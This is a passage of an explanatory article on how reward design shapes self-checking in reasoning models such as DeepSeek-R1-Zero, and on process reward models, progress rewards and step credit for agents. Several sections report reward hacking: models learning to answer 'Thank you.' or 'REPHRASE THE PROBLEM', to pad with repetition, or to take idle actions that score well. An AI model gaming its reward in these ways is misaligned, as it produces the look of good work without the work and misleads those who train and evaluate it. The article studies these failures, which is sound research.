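This evidence is weaker than the accuracy results. The ten words include "but" and "however", which are common in text that involves no checking. Longer solutions also contain more of almost any word. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 MATH problems to the base model and R1-Zero. Correct solutions from R1-Zero averaged 4,965 characters, about eight times the base model's 621. If DeepSeek counted reflective words per solution, those words may not have become a larger share of the text. The surge in "wait" also happened around step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution to 65,536 tokens. The algebra printed before the "aha moment" is correct, and the printed part of the second attempt repeats the same approach, so the example doesn't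 show that the model had found a mistake.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study by outside researchers, found that phrases beginning with "wait" or "alternatively" often mark where the model reconsiders what it has written.

### What R1-Zero rules out

R1-Zero is strong evidence that step rewards are not necessary for self-checking. It learned to check its work with a program grading its final answers, and no part of its reward depended on whether a step was sound or whether the solution contained a check. DeepSeek had also skipped fine-tuning on example solutions, so the model wasn't imitating corrections that someone had prepared. The result counts against Nathan Lambert's argument in September 2024 that self-correction would be extremely hard for a language model without some way to grade its steps.

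The pre-training text leaves a small gap in this argument. DeepSeek trained the base model on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text written by other models, but it noticed that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that the base model had seen a large amount of written-out reasoning. If those OpenAI models had been trained with step rewards, the base model could have picked up some of the effect. It probably didn't learn from o1, though, because DeepSeek gives its knowledge cutoff as July 2024, two months before OpenAI published o1's first chains of thought.

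The argument also doesn't extend to DeepSeek-R1, because R1 may be imitating training examples when it checks a result. DeepSeek first collected solutions by R1-Zero that had right answers and a readable format, and people and a language model rewrote them in a conversational style. Before any reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of the rewritten solutions, preferring those that included reflection and verification. DeepSeek warns that R1's vivid reasoning style mostly reflects choices made by the company's engineers.

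R1-Zero weakened an indirect argument that OpenAI trained o1 with process rewards. In 2024, Rush and Ritter had seen no evidence that "guess and check", which R1-Zero's training resembles, could teach a model to correct itself, so process rewards looked like the better explanation. R1-Zero provided such evidence in January 2025. It doesn't show how OpenAI trained o1, however, since OpenAI could have produced the same behaviour another way.

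### When answer rewards favour checking

Rewarding right answers can encourage a model to check its work, even if nothing detects the checks, because checking changes some of the answers. In an invented example, a model's first answer is right on 600 of 1,000 problems, and the model then checks every answer. A good check catches half of the errors and corrects 60% of those, but it also flags 10% of the right answers and makes half of those wrong. A poor check catches only 20% of the errors and corrects 30% of those, and it flags 20% of the right answers and makes half of those wrong.

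| | Good check | Poor check |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the check | 600 | 600 |
| Errors caught | 200 of 400 | 80 of 400 |
| Errors repaired | 120 | 24 |
| Right answers doubted | 60 of 600 | 120 of 600 |
| Right answers spoiled | 30 | 60 |
| Right after the check | 690 | 564 |

The good check raises accuracy from 60% to 69%, and the poor one lowers it to 56.4%.

Suppose half of the model's solutions contain the good check and the other half contain no check. Overall, 64.5% of them are then right. If GRPO treats them all as one large group, a right solution gets a weight of about +0.74 and a wrong one about −1.35. Solutions with a check are right more often, so their weights average about +0.09, compared with −0.09 for the others. Training will therefore make the words that begin a check slightly more probable. In a group of 16 solutions, chance would often hide this difference, but it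 adds up over millions of solutions. With the poor check, the signs reverse and the model gradually stops checking.

In general, let $p$ be the share of first answers that are right. The check catches a share $c$ of the errors and repairs a share $r$ of those it catches. It doubts a share $d$ of the right answers and spoils a share $s$ of those it doubts. Accuracy after the check is

$$p+(1-p)\,c\,r-p\,d\,s,$$

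so a reward on final answers favours checking when

$$(1-p)\,c\,r>p\,d\,s,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{c\,r}{d\,s}>\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For the good check, the ratio on the left is 0.30/0.05 = 6, so the check raises accuracy as long as fewer than about 86% of the first answers are right. For the poor check, the ratio is 0.6, so the check helps only on problems that the model gets right less than 37.5% of the time. The same checking habit can therefore be worth learning on hard problems but harmful on easy ones, where there are few errors to fix and many right answers to spoil. In practice, the rates will also vary with difficulty, since errors on hard problems are probably harder to catch.

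The Gemini model that Kumar and colleagues tested in 2024 clearly did not meet this condition before its special training, because its second attempts changed more than three times as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

Training can also change how often checks fix errors and how often they spoil right answers. Solutions in which a check fixes an error receive more reward than those in which it spoils a right answer, so the model learns to check better as well as more often. A model that checks poorly at first may either stop checking or improve enough to keep doing it.

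Training can also penalize longer solutions. If the extra text effectively incurs a penalty of $k$, it has to raise accuracy by more than $k$ for training to favor it. PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, usually subtracts a small penalty from the reward at every token for departing from the original model. Guo and colleagues point out that this may discourage long solutions. GRPO applies the penalty separately from the reward.

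Outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so a model gets no extra reward for finding a wrong step in a solution whose answer is already right. Outcome reward should therefore teach a model to check its answers more than its steps.

### Where the first checks come from

Reinforcement learning can make checks more frequent only if the model already writes some. Liu and colleagues examined whether DeepSeek-V3-Base did so before it was trained into R1-Zero. They gave it 500 MATH problems with R1-Zero's prompt and searched the responses for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again". They left out "wait" because it often appears without real reflection. They also had a language model judge each response, which helped remove false alarms.

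The base model already reflected on its work fairly often. In a problem about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. R1-Zero reflected more often, so reinforcement learning appears to have amplified an existing behavior.

Liu and colleagues also questioned whether longer solutions are a sign of more thinking. As first published, GRPO divides the weight of each solution by its length. Suppose two wrong solutions, one 500 tokens long and the other 5,000, each have a weight of −1.35. Each token then gets −0.0027 in the short solution and −0.00027 in the long one. Training discourages the long mistake less per token, so wrong solutions tend to get longer. For right solutions, the same division favours short ones.

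The team removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, and trained a small Qwen model with the original formula and with the corrected one. Solutions grew longer in both cases as the reward rose, but with the corrected formula the growth levelled off and wrong solutions ended up much shorter.

How much this bias affected R1-Zero is unclear. The formula in DeepSeek's paper doesn't include the division by length. In Liu and colleagues' measurements, R1-Zero's wrong solutions were about 1.7 times as long as its right ones, but the same was true of the base model.

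They also tested whether solutions with reflection were more often correct. For each question on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, they sampled 100 solutions and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective solutions were no more accurate. The checks may still have been useful, because a model may be more likely to reconsider when a solution is already going badly.

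### Giving a model the habit

If the amplification account is right, a model without these habits should benefit less from the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach a target of 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

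In one 2025 study, two models of about 3 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2, received identical reinforcement learning. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Before training, Qwen already verified its work and backtracked more often than Llama, and it did both more often as its score rose. Llama did little of either throughout training.

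Early in training, Qwen would comment on its attempts, writing for example that 8 × 35 is 280, "which is too high". Later it often left out the comments and tried one combination after another until one worked. A count of words such as "wait" or "check" would miss this kind of verification.

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so the comparison alone couldn't show that the habits caused the gap. The team therefore fine-tuned the models on a small set of example solutions before reinforcement learning, a step it called priming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples to show chosen habits: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

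Once primed with examples that included backtracking, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's performance. Extra text alone did not have this effect. Llama stayed at about 30–35% when primed with either empty chains of thought or chains of placeholder tokens as long as the real examples. Priming with examples that ended in wrong answers worked as well as priming with right ones. Llama apparently needed to learn how to work through problems before reinforcement learning could teach it to reach the right answers.

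When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened the other two. This would follow from the condition above if verification and backtracking did more to raise accuracy on Countdown.

Priming used examples from the same game, so the team also tried to teach the habits with more general text. They classified 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages and found that verification and backtracking were infrequent in both. They then built two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the four habits and one with almost none, and had a language model rewrite both in the same format. Llama trained on the first set then matched Qwen during reinforcement learning, while Llama trained on the second improved little.

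This control helps to rule out a lack of mathematical knowledge as the explanation. Liu and colleagues had also found that Llama 3.2 gained little from reinforcement learning, with its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rising only from 3.3% to 6.8%. After further pre-training on mathematical text, including questions paired with solutions, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.1% to 20.7%. They concluded that Llama had lacked knowledge of mathematics. In the experiment by Gandhi and colleagues, however, both versions of Llama were trained on the same amount of mathematical text, so the difference between them must come mainly from the habits shown in that text.

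### The same reward can fail

Other experiments show that rewarding only final answers doesn't reliably produce self-checking. In *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (Ye, Pham and colleagues, 2025), this reward produced self-checking in Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, but not in the same model on programming or in Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics.

The team judged these runs mainly by the length of the solutions, which is a weak measure of checking. It also used OpenRLHF, a software package in which Liu and colleagues found a length bias like GRPO's. That bias could explain some of the growth in the length of Qwen's mathematics solutions. The two failures are easier to interpret because the solutions didn't get longer despite the bias.

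Ye and colleagues then based 20% of the reward on exploration. In the simplest version, this meant length, so longer solutions received more reward whether or not they were correct. In both subjects, all the models in the study began to backtrack, verify results and consider alternatives. One reason was that the length reward offset the penalty PPO applies at every token.

One problem asks for the probability that a three-digit number ending in 0 is divisible by 4. After training on final answers alone, Llama counted 81 possible numbers instead of 90, found only the endings 40 and 80, and answered 2/9. After training with the length reward, it listed all ten possible endings, found that five are divisible by 4, and answered 1/2. It then confirmed the result with other arguments.

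A length reward doesn't depend on whether any step is right, so it is not process supervision. But it rewards something other than the final answer, so these later runs are not evidence that rewarding final answers alone is enough. In many cases the models learned to collect the extra reward by repeating themselves. The team also tried a version in which GPT-4o scored the effort and creativity of each solution.

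Most of Llama's gain on MATH500 came from fine-tuning on long chains of thought from another reasoning model, which raised its accuracy from 50.6% to 70.2%. Reinforcement learning with the exploration reward then added 3.2 points. Without this fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with the same reward raised the larger Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 13.3% to 23.3%.

### How much backtracking to teach

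A model that never reaches a right answer can't learn to find one from a reward on final answers alone. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with Sudoku in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* Their reward gave 0.9 points for a right answer and 0.1 for the right format. Without preparatory fine-tuning, the average reward stayed at 0.1, so the model had learned the format but almost never solved a puzzle. On most of the study's eight tasks, reinforcement learning alone produced solutions with no backtracking.

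The team next fine-tuned models on artificial solutions with different numbers of backtracks, then applied reinforcement learning. Each backtrack was a wrong turn followed by a return to the last valid point. A search program generated the solutions for Countdown and Sudoku. In the third task, Arc-1D, the model must infer a rule that transforms one row of numbers into another. The table shows the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B in percent.

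| Task | No backtracks | One | Two (Sudoku: five) | Three (Sudoku: ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D | 94.1 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
| Countdown | 38.6 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Sudoku | 11.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 28.0 |

Arc-1D was the easiest of the three tasks and Sudoku the hardest, so the best number of backtracks rose with difficulty. The best number for each task was the same with Qwen2.5-3B. With Llama 3.2 3B, it differed only on Sudoku, where ten backtracks did slightly better (26.9%) than five (25.2%). The team repeated the Countdown experiment with a newer model, Qwen3.5-2B, and one backtrack was again best, at 47.6% compared with 35.2% for none.

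The relationship with difficulty is plausible but rests on only three tasks, and some training runs were unstable. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B reached 28.9% with five backtracks but 0% with either one or ten, and a smooth effect of difficulty wouldn't produce such jumps.

Like Gandhi and colleagues, Cai and colleagues found that solutions with wrong answers could be useful starting data. But when they paired each solution with the wrong puzzle, later reinforcement learning became extremely ineffective. It seems the examples can contain mistakes as long as the reasoning is about the given problem.

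### Three attention heads

These studies infer from models' behaviour that reinforcement learning builds on abilities the base model already has. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of this inside the network. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with R1-Zero's two rewards, one for the right answer and one for the right format.

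Training made the model's output very regular. It lists one attempt after another and ends each with a verdict. For instance, when it has to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, it works out that 40 − 14 + 20 is 46 and adds "(not 28)". When it reaches 40 × 14 / 20 = 28, it adds "(this works)". This regularity let the researchers examine the network's internal state just before each verdict.

A linear classifier could usually predict from that state, with more than 90% accuracy, whether the attempt was right. Adding the classifier's direction to the state could also change the verdict, so that the model reported a solution when it hadn't found one, or reported none when it had.

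The team looked for the source of this signal in the model's attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Checking a Countdown attempt means comparing the result with the target number in the prompt. When the model had reached the target, 33 of its 576 heads put at least 10% of their attention on that number in the prompt.

The team switched these heads off on 300 problems that the model had previously solved and confirmed. The model then almost always rejected its correct solutions and kept searching. Switching off three of the heads, all in the same layer, had nearly the same effect.

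The base model had similar components before reinforcement learning. With five examples of the format in its prompt, it could play Countdown in the same style as the trained model. Switching off the heads that attend to the target also disrupted its verdicts on solutions, though often only partly, since it might reject a correct solution at first and accept it later. The three heads that were decisive in the trained model had a weaker effect in the base model. Andrew Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

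Countdown solutions are unusually easy to verify, because the prompt contains the target and the model only has to compare two numbers. The steps of a mathematical argument have no such target, so a model has to judge them using general knowledge. The experiment also used only correct solutions, so it shows that the model lost the ability to recognise success but doesn't test whether it can find an error in a chain of reasoning.

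The three heads are not the whole mechanism even for Countdown, since switching off different groups of heads, found by other selection methods, also stopped verification. The team repeated the experiment on a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained on solutions from the R1 project, and switched off 351 of its 1,920 heads. The model usually rejected the right solution at first, but then wrote "Wait", repeated the calculation and accepted it.

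## 2024–2026: Step scores as rewards in training

When a PRM ranks finished solutions, a wrong score can cause one bad selection. In reinforcement learning, the generator learns to write whatever scores well, including text that the PRM overrates, so a scoring error that was rare at first can become common over many updates.

The first results were positive but modest. In the MATH-SHEPHERD paper of December 2023, Peiyi Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open model, with PPO. They compared using an ORM's score at the end of each solution as the reward with using a PRM's score after every step. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

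| Reward | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| ORM score at the end | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| PRM score after every step | 84.1 | 33.0 |

Step scores added 2.3 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) wrote that automatically labelled process reward models usually improve on outcome reward models by 1–2%, which they thought raised "serious doubts over their utility".

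In January 2025, DeepSeek listed process reward models (PRMs) among the unsuccessful attempts in its R1 paper. It gave three reasons. General reasoning is hard to divide into well-defined steps. It is also hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. A learned PRM also leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek still thought PRMs were good at ranking solutions and guiding a search, but not useful enough to justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

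### What happens when step scores are summed

Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with its own reward plus all later rewards. If a PRM gives 0.9 to each step of a five-step solution, the first step's credit is 4.5. In a solution with twelve filler steps, which restate the question or announce what comes next, the first step gets 10.8 at the same score per step. This can happen even if the PRM makes no mistakes, since restating the question is correct. In best-of-N, Lightman and colleagues' product rule, which multiplies the step scores, would rank the short solution higher, by 0.59 to 0.28.

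In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on PRM800K and used its scores as the reward for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 MATH problems. The PRM could give negative scores, so a bad reasoning step lowered the summed reward, but training still collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

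In one training example, the first three of nine steps set out the approach and the other six carried it out. The PRM gave the opening steps high scores and several of the later steps low ones. Summing the step scores gave a credit of 2.54 to the first step and −1.07 to the first step marked as wrong. Over many solutions, credits like these taught the model to write the opening and never solve the problem. Self-checking could fail in a similar way, because a PRM that overrates deliberation could produce a model that deliberates at length without getting more answers right.

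### Credit from the worst step

Cheng and colleagues pointed out that many best-of-N systems rank a solution by its lowest step score, while training adds the scores up. They proposed using the minimum in training too. If step $w$ has the lowest score in a solution of $n$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } t>w.\end{cases}$$

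Twelve filler steps scored 0.9 each now get a reward of 0.9, the same as five would. The rule also changes how the model learns from an error. Solution B has four steps and goes wrong at step 3. Suppose the PRM gives those steps the scores in the first row below.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (wrong) | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| Summed credit | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
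| Worst-step credit | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

Summing the step scores gives even the faulty step positive credit, because the score for the valid division after it outweighs the penalty. The worst-step rule penalises the error, but it also penalises the two correct lines before it, much as a check of the final answer would.

In practice the team didn't change the training algorithm. It multiplied each score by a weight,

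$$r_i^*=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i,$$

and summed as before. With the team's setting of $T=0.1$, the weights for solution B are almost exactly 0, 0, 1 and 0, so only the −0.6 survives.

This kept training stable for much longer, and the model reached the same accuracy on MATH500 as with answer rewards in about 30% as many training steps. The team also tried using step scores on every problem and adding an answer check on a tenth of them. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in percent, with AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, separated from the other four benchmarks.

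| Reward | Other four benchmarks | AMC23 | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5 | 47.5 | 39.5 |
| Final answers only | 45.3 | 60.0 | 48.3 |
| Step scores only | 45.4 | 60.0 | 48.3 |
| Step scores and some answers | 46.0 | 82.5 | 53.3 |

The paper gives 49.3 as the average for step scores alone, but its five individual scores average 48.3, which ties with answer rewards. The mixture's five-point lead comes almost entirely from solving nine more problems on AMC23. With two other Qwen models, the mixture beat answer rewards by 3.8 and 2.7 points, so it probably helps somewhat. All these figures come from the best checkpoint saved during each run, which inflates every method's scores.

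Training on step scores alone still failed eventually. Around training step 270, the PRM's reward rose while the share of right answers fell sharply, because the model had learned to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The PRM reads from left to right, so it scored these phrases as harmless openings whether or not a solution followed. This happened in every run that relied only on the PRM. The worst-step rule therefore delays hacking but doesn't prevent it, which supports DeepSeek's third objection. Adding the answer check to a tenth of the problems prevented this failure in the main experiment. When the team doubled the weight of the step scores in another run, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions with right answers, and training collapsed within five updates.

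The rule also teaches self-correction poorly. If the model went on to correct the error in solution B and reach x = 4, the lowest score would still be −0.6, and the PRM would give no credit to the lines that fixed the error because they come after the worst step.

### Rewarding the change in the chance of success

Setlur and colleagues proposed that step rewards measure progress rather than correctness. They defined progress as how much a step raises or lowers the chance of reaching the right answer. Filler, such as restating the question, therefore gets no reward because it doesn't change that chance.

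The obvious way to do this turns out to add nothing. Let $V_h$ be the generator's own chance of success after step $h$, and pay it $V_h-V_{h-1}$ for that step. Over $n$ steps, the rewards add up to

$$(V_1-V_0)+(V_2-V_1)+\dots+(V_n-V_{n-1})=V_n-V_0.$$

Every intermediate value appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. After the last step the answer is either right or wrong, so $V_n$ is the outcome reward $R$. The credit for step $t$, including all later steps, is therefore $R-V_{t-1}$.

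That sum is the outcome reward minus a baseline that depends only on what the model wrote before step $t$. Subtracting this baseline can make training less noisy, but it doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all possible next steps add up to 1 and any amount added equally to all of them averages out. Crediting each step with only its own change, instead of the sum, also gives the same average update up to a constant factor. Setlur and colleagues therefore concluded that a generator gains nothing from being rewarded for its own progress on top of the outcome.

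They measured progress with a second model, which they called the prover. The weight for a step $a_h$ taken after the text $s_h$ is

$$Q^\pi(s_h,a_h)+\alpha A^\mu(s_h,a_h).$$

$Q^\pi$ is the generator's chance of success after the step, $A^\mu$ is how much the step changes the prover's chance of success, and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. The second term counts only the current step because, if training added the prover's later changes, the sum would telescope too and leave only another baseline.

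A good prover must have different success rates after good and bad steps. One simple prover is the generator with $K$ attempts, which succeeds if any of them is right. If the generator succeeds with probability $q$, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. For example, the generator might succeed 10% of the time from some point, 20% after a useful step and 5% after a bad one.

| Attempts by the prover | Before the step | After the useful step | After the bad step | Rewards |
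|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 5% | +0.10 and −0.05 |
| 4 | 34% | 59% | 19% | +0.25 and −0.16 |
| 128 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 and 0 |

The difference between the two steps is much clearer with four attempts, but with 128 the prover recovers from almost any mistake and the reward disappears. A prover that is too weak fails whatever the generator does. Provers should also roughly agree with the generator about which steps are useful, or the two terms will favor different steps.

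The team trained verifiers, called process advantage verifiers, to predict the prover's progress, and used them to train Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Accuracy was more than 7 points higher than with an ORM's reward alone, and the models needed only about a fifth to a sixth as much training to reach a given accuracy. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover even for the stronger 9-billion-parameter model, as well as for itself, so the generator was probably not just copying a better model.

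When the team rewarded the prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance, the generator learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". That step is useless, but a capable prover is still likely to succeed after it. In one example, the model had to count the ways to choose a committee of 4 from 25 people. It rephrased the question and wrote down the right formula, but then answered 104,005 instead of 12,650.

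A progress reward could also favour self-correction, unlike the worst-step rule. If an error cuts the prover's chance of success from 80% to 20% and a later line restores it to 80%, the error gets a reward of −0.6 and the repair gets +0.6. Since each step gets its own credit, the model has no reason to make mistakes on purpose just to fix them. But the experiments measured accuracy and how many new problems the models could solve, so they don't show that this reward taught more checking.

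### Step rewards learned from answer labels

Another response to DeepSeek's objections is to derive token-by-token rewards from answer labels, without defining or labelling any steps. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) did this by turning a language model's own probabilities into a score. The method compares a model $\pi_\phi$, which it trains as the reward model, with a fixed reference model:

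$$r_\phi(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}
=\sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Training uses the same loss as an ordinary outcome reward model (ORM), raising the total score of solutions with correct answers and lowering the score of the others. The total is β times the logarithm of the trained model's probability for the solution divided by the reference model's. A language model's probability for a whole solution is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm splits into one term per token, and each term serves as that token's reward. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the reward is β log 2, or about 0.69β.

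The team trained such models on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems and tested them with best-of-N on MATH. Adding step labels did not improve the results further. Being good at choosing solutions also didn't generally make the models better at writing them, which is a small piece of evidence against the idea that learning to grade automatically makes a model better at solving problems.

PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues introduced in February 2025, used these rewards for reinforcement learning. After each batch, an answer check labels the generator's new solutions, and the reward model trains on them before its token rewards are used to update the generator. If the generator starts producing text that scores well but leads to wrong answers, the next labels train the reward model to score such text lower. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024),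 PRIME combines the token rewards with the outcome reward and subtracts the average reward of the other solutions to the same problem.

PRIME reached the same training reward as outcome rewards alone in 40% of the steps and ended 6.9% higher. The final model, based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, beat the fine-tuned model it started from by an average of 15.1 points across several benchmarks, but that gain includes whatever outcome rewards alone would have achieved. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, PRIME's model averaged 48.9%, close to the 48.3% of their own model trained with outcome rewards, although the two models had different training data.

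It is less clear how well the token rewards identify useful steps. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that training fits only the total for a complete solution, but the method uses partial totals to judge unfinished ones. Many ways of dividing the credit among tokens give the same total, so fitting the total does not ensure that the partial totals are right. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) adds that such rewards can fit the training data as well as an explicit PRM but often generalise poorly. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), which adapts the idea to agents, notes that PRIME also needs outcomes that are simply right or wrong.

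### Are answer labels really less informative?

Step labels may add little information if answer labels can be turned into step rewards. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved a version of this for a fixed set of recorded attempts. Each attempt has $H$ steps, each with a true reward. Process supervision reveals every step's reward, while outcome supervision reveals only their sum. The method looks for the step-reward function whose sums best fit the recorded totals, then uses its values as if they were step labels.

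For any policy $\pi$, meaning any way of choosing steps, let $J(\pi)$ be its true average reward and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the average according to the estimated step rewards. With $N$ recorded attempts, the error is at most of the order of

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. $\mathcal R$ is the set of reward functions under consideration, which must include the true one. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which $\pi$ is more likely than the recorded data to take some step in some situation.

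The result is surprising because $C$ compares single steps rather than whole attempts. Suppose each attempt consists of 20 choices between two options, the choices in the data were made at random, and earlier choices don't affect later situations. A policy that always takes the first option makes each choice with twice the probability it has in the data, so $C=2$. But the policy's full sequence of 20 choices is about a million times as likely under the policy as in the data. Outcome labels would seem to require data that cover whole sequences, which could take exponentially more attempts.

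The proof works because different attempts pass through the same situations. An estimate could rate one step too high and a later one too low, and the total would still fit because the errors cancel. But if other attempts reach the same situation by different routes, the errors before and after it would have to cancel in every combination. This is possible only if the errors are nearly the same on every common route, in which case they do little harm.

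"No more difficult" here means up to polynomial factors in $H$, which can be large. The bound allows the data needed for a given accuracy to grow with the cube of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps could need a thousand times as many attempts.

A more serious limitation is that chains of thought rarely share situations in this sense. A language model's situation is everything it has written so far, so two solutions that differ in one early word never share a situation after that. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge, in discussing a related training method, that when tokens are the actions, the coverage of single steps essentially becomes the coverage of whole sequences. The guarantee then loses most of its advantage. A verifier would be more useful if it could treat two differently worded solutions that have both reached 2x = 8 as being in the same situation.

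The theorem therefore doesn't contradict Lightman and colleagues, who found that step labels trained better verifiers from the same solutions. They measured what a particular training method learned from limited data, while the theorem concerns what suitable methods could learn in principle. The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. Solution C, which has two wrong steps and the right answer, violates that assumption if the step rewards are meant to measure correctness.

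The same paper supports Setlur and colleagues on what to reward. It proves that using the change in any policy's chance of success as the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, essentially because the intermediate terms cancel when the changes are summed. Using the chance of success itself, which Monte Carlo labels like MATH-SHEPHERD's estimate, can lead to a policy whose average reward falls short of the best possible by at least 1/3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

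### Agents that act over many turns

By 2026, much of the new work on step rewards concerned agents, models that carry out a task over many turns by using tools or acting in an environment. In mathematics, GRPO can learn by comparing failed solutions with successful ones, but an untrained agent may fail every time. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, from December 2026, trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. In the first round of training, all eight attempts failed on 9 of 16 household tasks and on 14 of 16 shopping tasks. GRPO could learn nothing from those tasks because every attempt received the same reward.

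The paper's method, DM-PRM, asks a commercial model whether each step made progress towards completing the task. This "decision model" returns a probability $p$ instead of text. DM-PRM adds a credit to the weight that GRPO already gives the step:

$$c=\frac{p-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for all steps in the group. If the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.3, opening a fridge with a score of 0.8 gets +2, and an action with no effect and a score of 0.05 gets −0.5, even if every attempt failed. Each step receives only its own credit, so an agent can't collect more by making earlier steps look good through a long run of filler.

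The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. GraphGPO is a rival method that already compares steps by finding attempts that pass through the same situation.

| Training method | Household, familiar rooms | Household, new rooms | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 88.3 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0 | 93.6 | 75.9 |

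The gain from DM-PRM is large over plain GRPO but much smaller over a method that has its own way of assigning credit to steps. In one household task, the agent had to put a hot cup in a cabinet. The agent trained with GRPO and DM-PRM searched new places until it found a cup, heated it and put it away in nine steps. The agent trained with GRPO alone found a cup late and carried it around unheated until its 50 steps ran out.

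The team also replaced the decision model with a simple rule that gave every step a score of 1 unless it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result. The agent responded by looking around, examining objects and listing what it was carrying, all of which satisfied the rule. After 60 rounds it completed 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO and 72.1% for GRPO with DM-PRM. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large.

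Good step scores can also train an agent to do the wrong thing. An untrained shopping agent usually buys the wrong product, so buying gets low scores while searching gets high ones. Comparing all steps with one average trained the agent to browse more and buy less. The team solved this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches, so that the choice between searching and buying depended on the final reward.

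DM-PRM avoids training a PRM, but it depends on a closed model whose training data the team doesn't know. That model's input also includes whether the attempt succeeded, so its scores aren't independent of the outcome. Scoring cost less than $20 per run. The evidence covers one small agent model in two simulated environments, so gains of this size may not carry over to the strongest models.

### Facts as steps for search agents

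Search agents, which look up information over several turns before answering, have a similar problem. *STAMP* (2026) notes that open-web search has no standard labels for intermediate actions. A search may look useless until a later one shows its value.

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) uses facts as the unit of credit. Its agent searches, writes down the facts it finds and eventually answers. The system groups facts that mean the same thing and estimates how useful each one is from several attempts at the same question. If a fact appears in $N$ attempts and $S$ of those succeed, its value is

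$$V=\frac{S+0.5}{N+1}-\bar R,$$

where $\bar R$ is the success rate of all attempts. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed and a fact appears in three of the successful ones and nowhere else. Its value is 3.5/4 − 0.5 = 0.375. The added constants stop a few lucky attempts from giving a fact a perfect score.

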